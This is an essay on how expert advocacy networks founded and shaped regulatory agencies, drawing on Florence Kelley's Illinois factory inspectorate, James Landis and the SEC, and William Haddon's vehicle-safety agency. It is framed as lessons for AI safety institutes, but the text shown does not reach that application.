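# How expert advocacy networks have shaped new regulatory agencies, and what AI safety institutes can learn from them

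## What is an expert advocacy network?

An expert advocacy network is a group of professionals who share a body of knowledge and a policy aim, and who both advise on that policy and campaign for it with their funders and political allies. Such networks have helped create many regulatory agencies since the nineteenth century. Their members collected evidence of a harm, pressed for a law against it, often drafted part of that law, and then took posts in the agency that enforced it. A network that both drafts an agency's rules and supplies its first leaders or staff is that agency's *founding network*. Examples come from Victorian public health and modern data protection. A more recent example is the AI safety researchers and funders around the institutes that governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI models.

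### The factory inspector of Illinois

In the winter of 1891, Florence Kelley moved into Hull House, a Chicago settlement where middle-class reformers lived among immigrant workers. She was a socialist with a Cornell degree and some training in social research. Nearby, contractors known as "sweaters" ran crowded workrooms, many in tenement flats, where women and children finished garments for the big clothing firms.

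*Florence Kelley and the Anti-Sweatshop Campaign of 1892-1893* (Waugh, 1982) describes what Kelley did next. In May 1892 she suggested that the Illinois Bureau of Labor Statistics hire her to investigate the trade, and it did. She and her assistants canvassed the tenements house by house. By September she was telling audiences about the six to seven hundred sweatshops she had visited, and when a committee of the state legislature came to Chicago in February 1893, she helped show its members the workrooms. She also gave the committee a draft bill. The document list in Binghamton University's *How Did Florence Kelley's Campaign against Sweatshops in Chicago in the 1890s ...* distinguishes this draft from the act the legislature passed, so her text contributed to the law but was not all of it. Jane Addams, who ran Hull House, recalled in her memoir (Standard Ebooks edition) that the committee's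 own recommendations became the provisions of the act.

Governor John Altgeld signed the bill on 1 July 1893, after the House passed it 108 to 6. The law barred children under fourteen from factories and workshops, limited women to eight hours' work a day, set health rules for making clothes at home, and created an inspectorate of twelve with $12,000 a year. Altgeld offered the top post to Henry Demarest Lloyd, a well-known reformer who had spoken at the campaign's rallies. Lloyd declined and proposed Kelley. She hired Alzina Stevens, who had canvassed the tenements with her, and Mary Kenney, a union organiser who had also spoken for the bill.

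The new inspectors spent three months counting workplaces and explaining the law before they took anyone to court, as the Factory Inspectors of Illinois reported in *Prosecutions* (1894). Meanwhile, employers formed the Illinois Manufacturers' Association to get rid of the eight-hour clause, and in March 1895 the state supreme court struck down the clause in *Ritchie v. People* as a breach of the freedom to make contracts. The ban on child labour and the inspectors' powers survived, according to Northwestern University's *March, 1895*.

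Altgeld lost the 1896 election. His successor, John Tanner, promised Kelley she would keep her job but dismissed her in August 1897. According to Northwestern University's *December, 1897*, Tanner replaced her with Louis Arrington, who had worked for 27 years at the Illinois Glass Works in Alton, the firm that had resisted inspection most stubbornly. A court had convicted Arrington of violating the act he now had to enforce.

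### Four outcomes to judge an agency by

The founders of Kelley's inspectorate ran it for four years. That period is long enough to illustrate four outcomes on which agencies of this kind differ: mandate, independence, rigidity and legitimacy.

An agency's *mandate* is the set of harms it is ordered to address and the powers it has to address them. We can judge a mandate by comparing the statute with the problem. Kelley did this in her *Third Annual Report* (1895) and found her own law inadequate. It covered only manufacturing, which left out shops, laundries and offices. Illinois had not put its inspectors in charge of sanitation and protecting workers from injury, as other industrial states had. It gave them the "onerous duty" of keeping young children out of factories, which Kelley thought was a job for the school authorities. Fines ranged from $3 to $100. The loss of the eight-hour clause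 had also removed one of the three purposes for which, on her account, the legislature passed the act. A network can therefore lead the campaign, write a draft of the law and hold the agency's top post, and still end up with a much weaker mandate than it wanted.

An agency's independence can be formal or practical. *Formal independence* is legal protection from political control, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and separate funding. The test is who may dismiss the agency's head, and on what grounds. *Independence in practice* is how far the agency can decide, publish and hire without outside direction, whatever the law says. The test is what happens after it makes a decision that displeases somebody powerful. Kelley had a great deal of freedom in practice while Altgeld was governor. In an official report addressed to him, she accused the state's highest court of a "perverted application"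 of the Fourteenth Amendment. But the governor appointed the inspector, her assistant and all ten deputies, according to the extracts from the act in Binghamton University's *Florence Kelley and the Illinois Sweatshop Law*, and she was out of office within a year of the next election.

*Rigidity* is the failure of rules or doctrine to change when the evidence or the technology has changed. We can judge it by comparing when the facts changed with when the rule did. Illinois rose to third among American states in manufacturing between 1870 and 1890, and Kelley complained that its law still described the farming state of 1870. The rule on working hours did not catch up until 1910, when the same court upheld a ten-hour limit for women in *Ritchie v. Wayman*, a case described in Northwestern University's *3 Pivotal Court Cases*. The court was the rigid party here, while Kelley's office kept asking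 for new legislation. Her four years in the post are too few to tell whether her own doctrines would have become rigid over twenty.

*Legitimacy* is acceptance of an agency's authority. People may accept it because of who takes part (input), how the agency decides (process) or what it achieves (output). Useful signs are who obeys without a summons, who sues, and whether the harm shrinks. Kelley's office started well on input, since unions, women's clubs and clergymen had all campaigned for it. It also did well on process by spending three months explaining the law before the first prosecutions. On output, the tables in Kelley's report imply that children between fourteen and sixteen fell from about 8.5 per cent of the workers in inspected places in 1893 to about 4.5 per cent in 1895. Some of that fall may reflect only the inspectors' wider reach, because the number of men in the places they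 visited nearly tripled. Acceptance of the inspectors was broad, but it did not extend to the employers whose conduct had to change. The president of the glass company at Alton refused to comply with any provision of the law and threatened to shut the furnaces, and the town's mayor acted as the company's lawyer.

### What holds the experts together

The idea of an expert advocacy network builds on a narrower one from political science, the *epistemic community*. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, defined it as a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy there requires. Its members share four things:

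1. principled beliefs, which give them a reason, grounded in values, for acting at all;
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, from which they work out how a given policy would lead to a given result;
3. notions of validity, meaning the group's own criteria for weighing and accepting knowledge;
4. a common policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at a set of problems in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

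Haas, who had earlier studied pollution control in the Mediterranean, wanted to explain how governments come to agree on matters such as the ozone layer, where politicians cannot tell without help what is happening or even what is in their own interests. Uncertainty, often after a crisis, leads them to consult specialists, whose advice conveys their wider view of the world along with the facts. Haas argued that a community's influence lasts to the extent that its members gain power inside national administrations and international secretariats. He was careful to say that his theory concerns the influence of experts, not the correctness of their advice. Experts can agree and still be wrong, even if their community satisfies all four criteria.

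Kelley's circle broadly meets the criteria. Its members believed that a decent society does not put children to work in factories. They attributed low wages and disease to the contracting out of garment work, and they trusted surveys, head counts and site visits as sources of evidence. Their policy enterprise was a factory law with inspectors to enforce it.

The word "professionals" only loosely fits some of the people who did the work. Scharnau's *Elizabeth Morgan, Crusader for Labor Reform* shows that a union committee had investigated the Chicago sweatshops by September 1891, some months before Kelley took up the subject there. Elizabeth Morgan, who wrote the committee's report, had gone to work in an English mill at eleven and had little schooling. The city's labour assembly printed 10,000 copies of the report. Scharnau gave Morgan and Kelley joint credit for the act, and if he was right,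 the knowledge behind it came as much from organised workers as from trained researchers.

The allies did not all share one causal story either. Waugh noted the campaigners told middle-class audiences about infected clothing and labour audiences about heartless employers. Morgan thought the outcry over her report came more from fear of contaminated garments than from pity for the people who sewed them.

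The eight-hour day was the labour movement's rallying cry, and nobody had derived it from a study of fatigue. According to the extracts from the opinion that Binghamton University reproduces, the judges in *Ritchie* could find no reasonable ground, "at least none which has been made manifest to us", for treating eight hours as the point beyond which work injures a woman. Kelley replied that the real choice was between an unlimited day and some reasonable maximum. This is a fair argument for a limit, but in making it she conceded that the figure of eight hours had not come from expertise. By Haas's third criterion, the eight-hour clause was the weakest part of the law, and it was the part the court struck down.

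Kelley's later career also complicates Haas's claim about office. After her dismissal she became secretary of the National Consumers' League in New York. In 1907 she and her colleague Josephine Goldmark persuaded the lawyer Louis Brandeis to defend Oregon's ten-hour law for women before the United States Supreme Court. He asked them for published facts from factory inspectors, physicians, economists and others who knew industry at first hand, and built his brief on these instead of legal precedent. The Court upheld the law in *Muller v. Oregon* in 1908, and the Illinois ruling of 1910 followed. Her most durable victory came eleven years after she lost her post, and from outside government. Posts do carry influence, as Haas held, but only while members can keep them. A way of gathering evidence, and people who knew how to use it, survived the change of governor in Illinois.

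### Neighbouring kinds of group

Four other kinds of group look similar.

Members of an *interest group*, such as the Illinois Manufacturers' Association, share a stake but not necessarily an explanation. Haas proposed a test to distinguish interest groups from epistemic communities. If evidence contradicted its causal beliefs, an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. He cited the politics of whaling, where whale scientists, whaling industry managers and the environmental lobby acted as three distinct parties. Probably few real groups have fully passed this test. An expert advocacy network has donors to satisfy and a campaign to sustain, so it has more reasons than Haas's ideal epistemic community to keep arguing after the evidence has changed.

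An *advisory panel* answers the questions officials put to it and has no programme of its own. In November 2020, a panel of outside experts advised the US Food and Drug Administration against approving the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, but the agency approved it the following June.

The political scientist Paul Sabatier used the term *advocacy coalition* for people who share a set of core policy beliefs and work together over many years. Its members include legislators, officials, lobbyists and journalists as well as researchers. A standard example is the American clean-air coalition of environmental groups, sympathetic members of Congress and pollution-control officials. An expert advocacy network gets its authority mainly from its members' expertise, which an advocacy coalition does not require. Such a network can be part of a coalition. The alliance of Hull House, women's clubs and trade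 unions that got the Illinois act passed was a coalition in Sabatier's sense, with Kelley and her fellow investigators as the expert network at its core.

In the 1990s, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a *transnational advocacy network* as activists in several countries who are united more by shared values than by shared expertise. When their own government will not listen, these activists typically seek help abroad. Under the military junta of 1976 to 1983, for example, Argentine human rights groups brought evidence of disappearances to Amnesty International and the US Congress, which then put pressure on the regime.

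### Capture, and how founders differ from it

*Capture* means steering an agency toward the interests or outlook of one group, usually the industry it regulates. In 1971, the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries commonly acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Arrington's appointment in Illinois looks like a textbook example. Kelley later wrote that no glass manufacturers were prosecuted during his whole time in office. She was not a neutral witness to her successor's record, but his 27 years with the company and his conviction under the act do not depend on her account.

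A manufacturer in 1894 might have answered, with some justification, that campaigners had captured the inspectorate first. Kelley had lobbied for the law, she filled posts with her allies, and her annual reports also served as what Northwestern University's *The Factory Inspection Reports* calls "advocacy petitions". If capture includes steering an agency toward a group's *outlook*, control by a founding network can qualify.

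The founders' influence nevertheless differs from industry capture in two ways. First, glass manufacturers saved money when nobody prosecuted them, whereas Kelley and her colleagues had no comparable private stake in a prosecution. Second, industry capture pulls an agency away from the purpose for which the legislature created it, and the usual signs are missed inspections and uncollected fines. Founders, who helped write that purpose into law, pull the agency toward it as they understand it. They therefore tend to go too far or look too narrowly, for example by reading more into the law than it contains or by focusing on the harms their own discipline taught them to see. Haas recorded similar worries among critics of expert government, who feared that it shuts the public out of decisions and neglects what other fields know.

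Industry capture is easier to detect than bias among an agency's founders, because it can be traced through payments and past employment. Founders usually believe what they say, and said it publicly before they took office. Finding their bias requires asking which harms the agency never looked for, and the people best qualified to answer often belong to the same network.

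## How do drafters become regulators?

Florence Kelley went from investigating sweatshops to policing them in little more than a year. Edwin Chadwick had taken much the same route in English public health in the 1840s. This route usually has six steps: the network defines a problem, waits for a crisis, gives politicians a ready draft, wins the first appointments, recruits staff from its own circle, and issues the first rules. At each step the network offers something politicians lack, but somebody can stop it.

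The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934 to police the sale and trading of stocks and bonds, is a good case because James Landis, a young Harvard law professor, was involved in nearly every step. He assessed the result twice, in a 1938 book and in a 1960 report to President-elect John F. Kennedy, and reached different conclusions.

### From a diagnosis to a statute

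After the crash of 1929, the difficult question was what a law should do about investors' losses. Most states already had "blue sky" laws, and many of these let an official forbid the sale of a security he thought unsound. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer in the Oregon case and by now a Supreme Court justice, preferred to make sellers disclose the facts and leave the judgment to buyers. Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor with great influence over President Franklin Roosevelt, was a disciple of Brandeis, and Landis had clerked for Brandeis. Their approach appealed to politicians because a government that only requires disclosure never has to vouch for a share that later collapses.

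A network can lose at this first step if a rival reaches the president sooner, as happened in 1933. Huston Thompson, who had served on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), drafted Roosevelt's first securities bill. According to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*, Thompson modelled it on the blue sky laws, and Congress found it too strict in some places and too lenient in others.

The idea of a federal securities law was older than the crash. In *Should the Federal Securities Act of 1933 be Modified*, Landis defended the Act and traced its outline to the Taylor bill, which grew out of a government committee's work during the First World War. Neither that bill nor the later Denison bill became law. By 1933, the situation had changed because of the crash and Senate hearings in which the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora exposed the conduct of the big banks. Congress passed fifteen other statutes in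 Roosevelt's first hundred days. Experts cannot produce a crisis, but they can have a plan ready when politicians have no time to make one. The risk at this step is that the crisis never comes, or passes before the plan is ready.

Congressman Sam Rayburn asked Roosevelt's aide Raymond Moley for an alternative to Thompson's bill, and Moley asked Frankfurter. Frankfurter sent Landis and Benjamin Cohen, a shy lawyer with what Henriques (2023), in *Taming the Street*, calls "a gift for writing sound statutes". He added Thomas Corcoran, a sociable lawyer already working in the government, as a foil for the other two. In April 1933 the three shut themselves up in a Washington hotel and wrote a bill. According to the encyclopedia entry *Securities Regulation*, the House passed their bill but the Senate passed Thompson's, and the House version won only when the two chambers met to settle the difference.

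Few legislators can rewrite a technical bill, which protects the drafters' work but leaves the drafters open to attack. When Corcoran and Cohen's second bill, on the stock exchanges, reached the House in 1934, Time reported that few members understood its technicalities and even fewer cared to. Fred Britten, an Illinois Republican, attacked its authorship instead. He blamed "the scarlet fever boys in the little red house in Georgetown", meaning the two drafters, who shared a house there.

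Research on policy design offers some support for the idea that experts gain influence when an established approach is being replaced. *Policy Experts and Policy Design in Regulatory Agencies* (Zarkin, 2024) reviews earlier case studies, many of them about British economic policy, in which experts designed much of the policy while one governing theory replaced another. At such times both the goals and the means may be new, so officials have little relevant experience.

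Zarkin then looked at three decisions of the Federal Communications Commission between 1982 and 1989, when deregulation was displacing the older approach to telephones and broadcasting. He distinguishes four roles for experts. A *technician* works out or justifies a design that the leaders have already chosen, an *honest broker* compares several designs without preferring one, a *formulator* writes a design on request, and an *initiator* also puts the issue on the agenda. In all three cases, conditions favoured the economists because the commission had a broad mandate and its chairmen liked economic advice. Yet the economists were formulators in the first case, technicians in the second and initiators in the third. A change of approach therefore gives experts a chance to design policy, but how much they design varies between decisions.

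Zarkin proposes that the experts' role depends partly on how firmly leaders already prefer a particular design. Rayburn wanted a workable securities law but had no draft of his own, so the three men in the hotel were formulators. Kelley was an initiator because she brought the sweatshops to the state labour bureau's attention before anyone there had asked. These categories fit loosely, since Zarkin's experts are analysts whom the government employs or hires, and Kelley and Frankfurter both started outside it.

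### From the statute to the commission

Congress made the FTC responsible for enforcing the 1933 Act, and Roosevelt appointed Landis, one of the Act's drafters, to the commission. An agency with a new statute needs someone who can explain it from the start, and hardly anyone outside the drafting group could have done so.

A president can also stop a network most easily at the appointment stage, by choosing someone else. When the SEC opened in 1934, Roosevelt gave the chair to Joseph Kennedy, a Wall Street speculator. Landis got an ordinary seat and became chairman in 1935, after Kennedy left. Cohen and Corcoran never sat on the commission. Still, the reformers did well in the first five appointments. Three seats went to Landis and two others from the FTC, and a fourth went to Pecora.

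The new commission recruited in the same way. The FTC's securities staff moved there. William O. Douglas, a Yale law professor who had criticised the 1933 Act as too weak, came to run a study of failed companies and succeeded Landis as chairman in 1937. In his *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* (1960), Landis recalled that most of the leading graduates of the better law schools chose public service in the 1930s. A network can supply people like these, who will take a government salary because they believe in the work, but a legislature that dislikes the result can cut the agency's payroll.

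The first rules drew directly on what the drafters knew. Under the 1933 Act, a company had to file a registration statement with the details listed in Schedule A of the Act before it sold new securities. The statement took effect after twenty days unless the agency intervened. The agency's formal power was to issue a stop order, which could ruin an offering. The staff came to rely instead on the milder "deficiency letter", in which they told the company what was wrong and let it amend the statement. The Act does not mention such letters, and Landis later called them "a most valuable extra-legal development". Someone who had helped write the twenty-day clause probably saw sooner than most how much bargaining power it gave the staff.

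Authorship had drawbacks too. Critics complained that Schedule A required so much disclosure that companies would stop raising money during a depression. SEC Historical Society writers suggest that Landis may have put his commitment to full disclosure ahead of practicality. The SEC introduced a shorter form for established companies in early 1935, while Kennedy was still chairman.

The courts could also stop a rule. In 1936, in *Jones v. SEC*, the Supreme Court ruled against the commission for refusing to let an oil-royalty dealer withdraw his registration once an inquiry had begun. The commission survived, though the majority compared its methods to those of the Star Chamber. The Conversation's *Reinventing the rationale for market intervention* credits Landis with as much skill in handling politicians and judges as in drafting laws.

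### What Congress changed

The drafters got most of what they wanted in 1933 but much less in 1934, by which time Wall Street had organised. Legal History Blog (2009) describes Landis, Cohen and Corcoran fighting the leading corporate lawyers while Frankfurter sent encouragement from across the Atlantic and Roosevelt waited to see who would win.

Their exchange bill would have barred brokers from also trading on their own account, because a broker who does both can profit at a customer's expense. Congress told the new commission to study the question instead. The bill also fixed limits on borrowing to buy shares, but Congress let the Federal Reserve Board set and adjust them. Congress softened the 1933 Act too, although Landis had argued in print against changing it. The amendments gave investors less time to sue over a false registration statement and reduced the damages underwriters faced.

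In the largest change to the drafters' plan, the Senate insisted that a separate commission regulate the exchanges instead of the FTC. Many on Wall Street hoped that a new body would be easier to deal with than the FTC. Landis therefore made his name as a regulator at an agency that he and the other drafters had not proposed.

### Accountants and exchanges as the first line

The SEC could not inspect every company's books or watch every trade, and the two statutes did not require it to. The 1933 Act required financial statements certified by an independent accountant, and it made the accountant liable to investors if the statements were false. This gave accounting firms a reason to refuse dishonest clients before any official saw the statements. The 1934 Act left the exchanges to discipline their own members, under rules the SEC could order them to change.

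Landis understood that this design depended on people he did not control. In October 1933 he went to the Waldorf-Astoria to explain the first Act to New York's certified public accountants. He opened his address, *The Securities Act of 1933*, by confessing that their field was still "much of a heathenish mystery" to him. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*, he also thought that without the support of business, government would have to intrude so far into the details of business that regulation would become "a bureaucratic blight". *Discovering Patterns in Regulatory History* (Eisner 1994) finds similar arrangements across the New Deal, whose agencies often drew on private expertise by supervising industries that regulated themselves.

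The method let a small agency cover a large market, and it made allies of the corporate lawyers who had fought the drafters, because preparing disclosures became a lucrative practice for them. But it worked only as well as the private enforcers did, and in 1938 serious failures by both the stock exchange and auditors came to light. In March the public learned that Richard Whitney, a former president of the New York Stock Exchange, had been stealing from clients, and that some of his colleagues had known for months. In December a fraud emerged at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, where the auditors had certified roughly $20 million of assets that did not exist. Landis had left the SEC by then. Douglas used the Whitney scandal to force the exchange to reorganise, which he could hardly have done without the supervisory powers in the 1934 Act.

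### Landis in 1938 and in 1960

Landis left the SEC in 1937 to become dean of Harvard Law School, and the following year he published his lectures as *The Administrative Process*. He was answering, among others, Roosevelt's own Brownlow Committee, which in 1937 had called the independent commissions a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government and wanted the president to have more control over them (report reprinted in Teaching American History's *Excerpts from the President's Committee on Administrative Management*).

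*James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* (Cuéllar, 2015) describes Landis's case for agencies. In a book he dedicated to Rayburn, Landis called them "our generation's answer to the inadequacy of the judicial and the legislative processes". He argued that judges must wait for cases and know only a little about each subject, while legislators lack the time and knowledge to manage an industry. An agency can specialise, and because it makes rules, prosecutes and decides cases, what it learns from one job improves its work on the others. Courts and Congress would still check it, but Landis thought its professionals needed protection from political superiors. He wanted more agencies, and he wanted legislators to rely on them for drafting, which would have made his own path from drafting a law to enforcing it a normal part of government.

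His report to John F. Kennedy, 22 years later, reads like the work of a disappointed man. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which allotted airline routes, had taken an average of 32 months on the formal cases it closed in 1960. The Federal Power Commission had announced that its existing staff would need 13 years to clear its pending gas-price cases and that even triple the staff would not catch up until 2043. The SEC's twenty days had become 40 to 60. Presidents had used seats on commissions to repay political debts, and too many members treated the position as a stepping stone to a job in the industry.

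Landis described industry influence more carefully than most critics of the time. He mentioned bribery, but he worried more about honest regulators who gradually came to see the public interest as the industry saw it. Company representatives called every day and often brought useful ideas, while the public rarely appeared except to complain. One remedy he favoured was a "public counsel", an official who would argue the public's side before the agency. He thought this official's effectiveness would be nearly proportional to "his capacity to irritate the agency members".

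At least part of the change was in the agencies rather than in Landis, and the best evidence is the SEC's staffing. In 1950 Congress authorised 1,060 employees for the commission, which received 496 registration statements that year. In 1960 Congress authorised 954 employees, and the commission received 1,628 statements, more than three and a half times as many per authorised employee. Landis's claim that the quality of the people had declined is weaker, because it rests on what "most observers" admitted and on his own memory of the 1930s, when he was one of those people.

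Ritchie (1980), in *Reforming the Regulatory Process*, ties Landis's loss of faith to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which he chaired in 1946 and 1947 and where he later represented one of the parties. The airlines campaigned against his reappointment and President Truman dropped him, which gave him both first-hand knowledge of industry pressure and a grievance.

In 1960 he was also looking at a wider range of agencies, weak as well as strong. Much of his confidence in 1938 had come from the SEC, a young agency with a popular cause and staff who had joined for that cause. The SEC still came out fairly well in 1960. He called its problems "relatively simple" and blamed many of its delays on lack of money.

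His main reversal concerned the president's power over the agencies. He had defended their independence against the Brownlow Committee, but now he wanted every agency chairman to serve at the president's pleasure, and an office near the president to coordinate policy on transport, communications and energy. He did not want the White House deciding individual cases, and he attacked the Eisenhower administration for meddling in them. Kennedy asked him to carry out the plan, and Cuéllar records that Congress objected strongly.

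Landis never gave up on expert commissions, but he stopped assuming that a well-designed one would keep attracting good people. He warned Kennedy that "poor men will wreak havoc with good laws". Cuéllar criticizes the 1938 book for paying little attention to the incentives and politics on which such agencies depend. That seems right, and Landis's own career may explain it. At the SEC, Frankfurter's circle and a sympathetic president had supplied able people, so he had little reason to ask where the next ones would come from.

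By 1960 the founders had lost their hold on appointments to the commission, but the staff was still excellent. Landis thought some of the commissioners could not grasp the problems in front of them, and that the SEC was "in a sense" the "captive of its staff". He expected some improvement from only one recent appointment, that of a career employee.

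## How do founders shape an agency's mandate?

Landis and his fellow drafters believed that investors lost money mainly because sellers hid the facts, so the SEC got strong powers over what companies disclose and almost none over bad investments that were fully disclosed. If this pattern is general, an agency's mandate reflects its founders' theory of what causes harm, and the agency misses whatever the theory leaves out. American car safety supports the first part of that claim but complicates the second. The US Atomic Energy Commission is a harder case, because Congress added the most troublesome part of its mandate eight years after the founders' campaign.

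### Two theories of road deaths

American road safety experts in the 1950s included traffic police, driving teachers and many associations led by the National Safety Council, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of the airbag by a former insurance executive who had favoured requiring it. These experts held that drivers caused almost every accident and that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. Their slogan was "the three E's": enforcement, education and engineering. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024) retells at length the attack on this establishment by the lawyer Ralph Nader, who complained that "engineering" had come to refer only to highways, not cars.

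The rival theory came from physicians and engineers. Hugh De Haven had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wondered why, so he studied people who had lived through falls of up to 150 feet. In 1942 he concluded that the body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across it rather than along its length. A Cornell project that grew out of his work then examined crashes in Indiana. It reported in 1952 that most fatal rural crashes involved people thrown from the car, and that doors, steering assemblies and windshields killed most of the victims who stayed inside.

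William Haddon, a physician in New York State's health department, turned these findings into an epidemiology of injury. He adopted the psychologist James Gibson's idea that all injuries come from a transfer of energy to the body, whether as heat, radiation or, in a car crash, mechanical force. With a colleague, James Goddard, he distinguished the crash itself from the "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car. They also applied the public health rule that "passive" protection, which requires no effort from the person it protects, works better than "active" protection, such as a belt that someone must remember to fasten.

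Haddon, in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, a paper he wrote around the end of 1967, divided the problem into three phases. He later crossed the phases with three kinds of cause to make a grid that researchers now call the Haddon matrix. Suppose that a man drives home at night after drinking, misses a bend and hits a bridge pillar. The matrix for his crash might look like this:

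| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the crash** | He has been drinking and reacts late | The brakes are worn | The bend has no warning sign |
| **During the crash** | He is not wearing a belt | The rigid steering shaft points at his chest, and the door latch is weak | No guard rail shields the pillar |
| **After the crash** | He is bleeding heavily | Petrol leaks from the tank | The ambulance crew has no training in first aid |

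Each cell is a separate chance to save him. A better latch might keep him in the car even if he is drunk, and a trained crew might save him even if the latch fails. The older experts worked mostly in the top left cell. Haddon worked there too, writing a good deal about alcohol, but he thought the middle row offered large gains that nobody had pursued. He estimated that at least one car in five would injure an occupant before it was scrapped, so designers had to treat crashes as a normal use of the product.

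The matrix sorts causes but doesn't rank them, so an official who fills in all nine cells still does not know which one to spend money on. Haddon's emphasis on the vehicle came from the separate rule about passive protection, which later caused more trouble than the matrix did. Other users have since expanded the matrix. The Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, for example, has a fourth column for the social environment.

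### What Congress took from the theory

Haddon's ideas reached Congress through a small group of people. In New York he had met Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then an aide to the governor. Moynihan moved to the US Department of Labor and in 1964 hired Nader as a part-time consultant. Nader helped Senator Abraham Ribicoff prepare hearings on traffic safety, and in November 1965 he published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which brought De Haven's research and the idea of the second collision to a wide audience. General Motors hired detectives to investigate Nader's private life, and its president had to apologise to him before Ribicoff's subcommittee. Resistance to a federal law weakened quickly after that.

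President Johnson signed two laws on 9 September 1966. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the government to set binding safety standards for new vehicles. Johnson's own bill had only permitted such standards, and the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress credits Ribicoff with pressing for mandatory ones. The Highway Safety Act dealt with drivers and roads, but it left the programmes to the states, and the federal government could only withhold money from those that failed to adopt an approved one. Congress thus put the strongest federal powers in the vehicle column of Haddon's matrix, partly because Haddon's circle had convinced it and partly because states had always controlled the rules of the road.

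The committee reports in both houses repeated the idea of the second collision. Scholars disagree about how much else Congress accepted. Albaum found nothing in the legislative history that clearly favoured passive devices or told the agency to force manufacturers to invent new ones. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), the fullest legal history of the agency, hold that one of its main tasks was to compel innovations the industry would not otherwise pursue. There is support for both readings. The Senate report called safety "the overriding consideration", but the statute required every standard to be "practicable" and to use objective criteria. Congress accepted the founders' account of how people get hurt but did not name their preferred remedy in the Act, and judges later enforced the Act as written.

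### The founders in office

Johnson put Haddon in charge of the new agency, which in 1970 became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The first standards were due on 31 January 1967, less than five months after the signing, and Congress told the agency to base them on existing ones. An obvious model was the list of 17 required devices, including padded dashboards and impact-absorbing steering wheels, that the government's buying office had already made under a 1964 law on federal car purchases.

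The agency met the deadline with 20 standards. Nader protested that it had given in to the manufacturers by weakening or postponing much of what it had first proposed, and William Stieglitz, a safety engineer who had advised on the standards, resigned over them. The criticism was a fair description of the standards, which mostly wrote current good practice into law, but it was less fair to Haddon, because Congress had set both the timetable and the starting point. Congress took the same shortcut in 1970 with workplace exposure limits. The modest first standards still mattered more than almost anything the agency did later.

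Haddon left in 1969 to run the insurers' research institute, where, according to his obituary in Time, he compared the car industry's resistance to airbags to Watergate. By then the agency had begun work on a rule that followed directly from its founders' theory and required passive restraints, which in practice meant airbags. Chrysler sued, and in 1972 a federal appeals court blocked most of the rule because the test procedure was not objective enough. By Mashaw and Harfst's count, the agency lost six of the ten cases it fought over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges repeatedly asked for evidence from real traffic that a device would work, which could not exist for a device that no manufacturer yet installed.

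The Chrysler ruling left only one option, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts. Ford had championed the device. The agency had opposed it, arguing that a system that forces people to act is not passive, but included it in its proposal after Ford executives met President Nixon. Manufacturers fitted interlocks to 1974 models, and motorists flooded Congress with complaints. Safety campaigners estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned them that autumn, along with any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. It also gave itself a veto over future rules of this kind. The public blamed the agency for a device that broke the founders' rule against relying on the user.

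In 1977 President Carter appointed Joan Claybrook, who had worked at NHTSA under Haddon and afterwards for Nader, to head the agency. The Transportation Department issued a new passive-restraint rule that year, and during her term the agency began crash-testing new cars and publishing the results for buyers. Nader called for her resignation that same year because he thought the airbag timetable was far too slow. The delay he expected came in 1981, when the Reagan administration withdrew the rule. The Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider, and airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the late 1990s.

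### From standards to recalls

The 1966 Act also let the agency oversee the recall of defective cars. The Act's supporters expected little from this power, since broken parts cause few crashes. A 2008 study for Congress attributed 2.4 per cent of accidents to vehicle failure. But judges who found fault with the agency's standards were more lenient about recalls. They accepted that a part was defective if it had failed more than a trivial number of times, even when nobody could show why it failed or that it had injured anyone. Congress strengthened the recall power in the same 1974 law that banned the interlock. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980, while by NHTSA's own account no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986.

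Mashaw and Harfst argue that the agency shifted from rules to recalls because American legal culture distrusts general rules made in advance but accepts penalties after something has gone wrong. If they are right, the agency moved away from its founders' theory. A recall returns a car to the condition its designers intended, so it does not address designs that injure people while working as intended, which was the problem that started the campaign.

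The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this history before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He said that the agency never stopped issuing rules and that recalls did not jump after its defeats in court. He agreed that output fell, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting documents ignores their content, since most of the later rules required equipment that manufacturers were already installing. They are more convincing than Coglianese on the standards. Their low opinion of recalls is less well supported, and they cite one econometric study that estimates that recalls cut accidents involving the recalled models by about ten per cent.

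Nader judged the agency more harshly. On its thirtieth anniversary, he called it "nothing more than a consulting firm for the auto industry", according to The Spokesman-Review.

### Lives saved, and by which part of the theory

In 2002, 43 safety standards applied to cars and light trucks, and NHTSA could show that ten of them had saved lives. Seven standards from the early 1970s or before accounted for nearly all the lives it credited to standards that year. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* gives the agency's latest totals as more than 860,000 deaths prevented between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019.

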